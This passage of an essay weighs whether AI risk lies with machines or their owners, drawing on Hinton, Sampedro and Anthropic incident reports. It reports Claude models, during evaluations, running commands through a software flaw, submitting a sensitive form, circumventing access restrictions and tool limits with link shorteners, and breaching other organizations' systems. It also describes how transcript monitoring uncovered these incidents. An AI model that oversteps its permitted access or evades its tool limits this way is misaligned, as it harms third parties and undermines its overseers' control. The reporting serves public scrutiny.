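But Hinton also holds the owners responsible. In the 2025 interview he complained that big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any, and he urged the public to put pressure on governments. He thought the pursuit of profit made both a takeover and deliberate misuse more likely. Hinton therefore gives the same advice as Sampedro, to watch the owner, but he thinks it covers only part of the problem.

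### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) provides some real cases for the question of machine or owner. It describes things that Claude, the company's AI system, did on the internet while working on tests and internal tasks. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to evade the limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

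Nobody at Anthropic intended any of this, which counts against the idea that all the danger lies in the owner's wishes. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web and filling in forms, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most cases Claude could not finish the task within the rules and worked around them when it should have stopped. This resembles an early step in Hinton's argument, where a machine pursues a harmless goal in a way that nobody approved.

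It is still far from loss of control. People had given Claude its goals, and Anthropic was able to stop it by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request, so outsiders can do little to check that judgment.

The owner's safeguards were also at issue. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic thought it could probably have avoided some failures by stating more clearly which targets, actions and parts of the network were allowed. But it added that people give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day, so clear instructions can't be the only protection.

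A month earlier the company had described more serious cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions, as is usual in such tests. The people who set up the tests are much more at fault here, since a model that believes it is in an exercise has less reason to hold back.

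How Anthropic found the incidents is just as relevant to Sampedro's advice. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, it came across some transcripts the search had missed. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

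So for months the owner did not know what its machine had done. Inspectors who questioned only Anthropic's executives in the spring of 2026 would have learned nothing about the January incident. But preparing for outside scrutiny helped reveal it. That is a good argument for watching owners, provided that inspectors can also examine what the machines do.

### An accusation against an owner

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in 2023, and others signed the MisAnthropic Statement. The center announced it under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The 2023 statement was a single sentence about a risk that named no company as responsible, and Amodei signed it. In the new statement, the signatories accused his company, Anthropic, of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, although the company warns that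 such AI might "concentrate power and escape human control."

That accusation combines both sides of the argument, Oliver's 2023 complaint about concentrated power in the industry and Hinton's fear of machines escaping human control. The signatories hold the owner responsible for bringing the dangerous machine closer. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, and that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. Such lawsuits apply Sampedro's principle literally, since the owner has to answer in court for the robot.

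The signatories held different views on extinction. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that they included Nobel and Turing laureates as well as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Someone could sign because the company was reckless, or because its talk of safety seemed to be a bid for power.

So8res (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, starts from the fear of extinction and arrives at the owner's responsibility. The post considers the defense that company leaders can't stop the race but can at least run it more safely than their rivals. So8res is unsure whether that is a moral reason to build something that threatens everyone's life, but argues that anyone who accepts it has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make the race seem unavoidable.

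The two sides still disagree about whether AI would be dangerous in the hands of a careful, public-spirited owner. Carlos López Blanco (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial*, another *Letras Libres* essay, attributes the risks to the judgment of those who design, launch and manage AI, and wants regulation to apply to people, not algorithms, according to the magazine's summary. On that view, better people under better rules would remove most of the danger. For Hinton, a public laboratory with excellent managers would face the same difficulty as a private one if it built a machine much smarter than its staff. Sampedro does not answer that case in his column.
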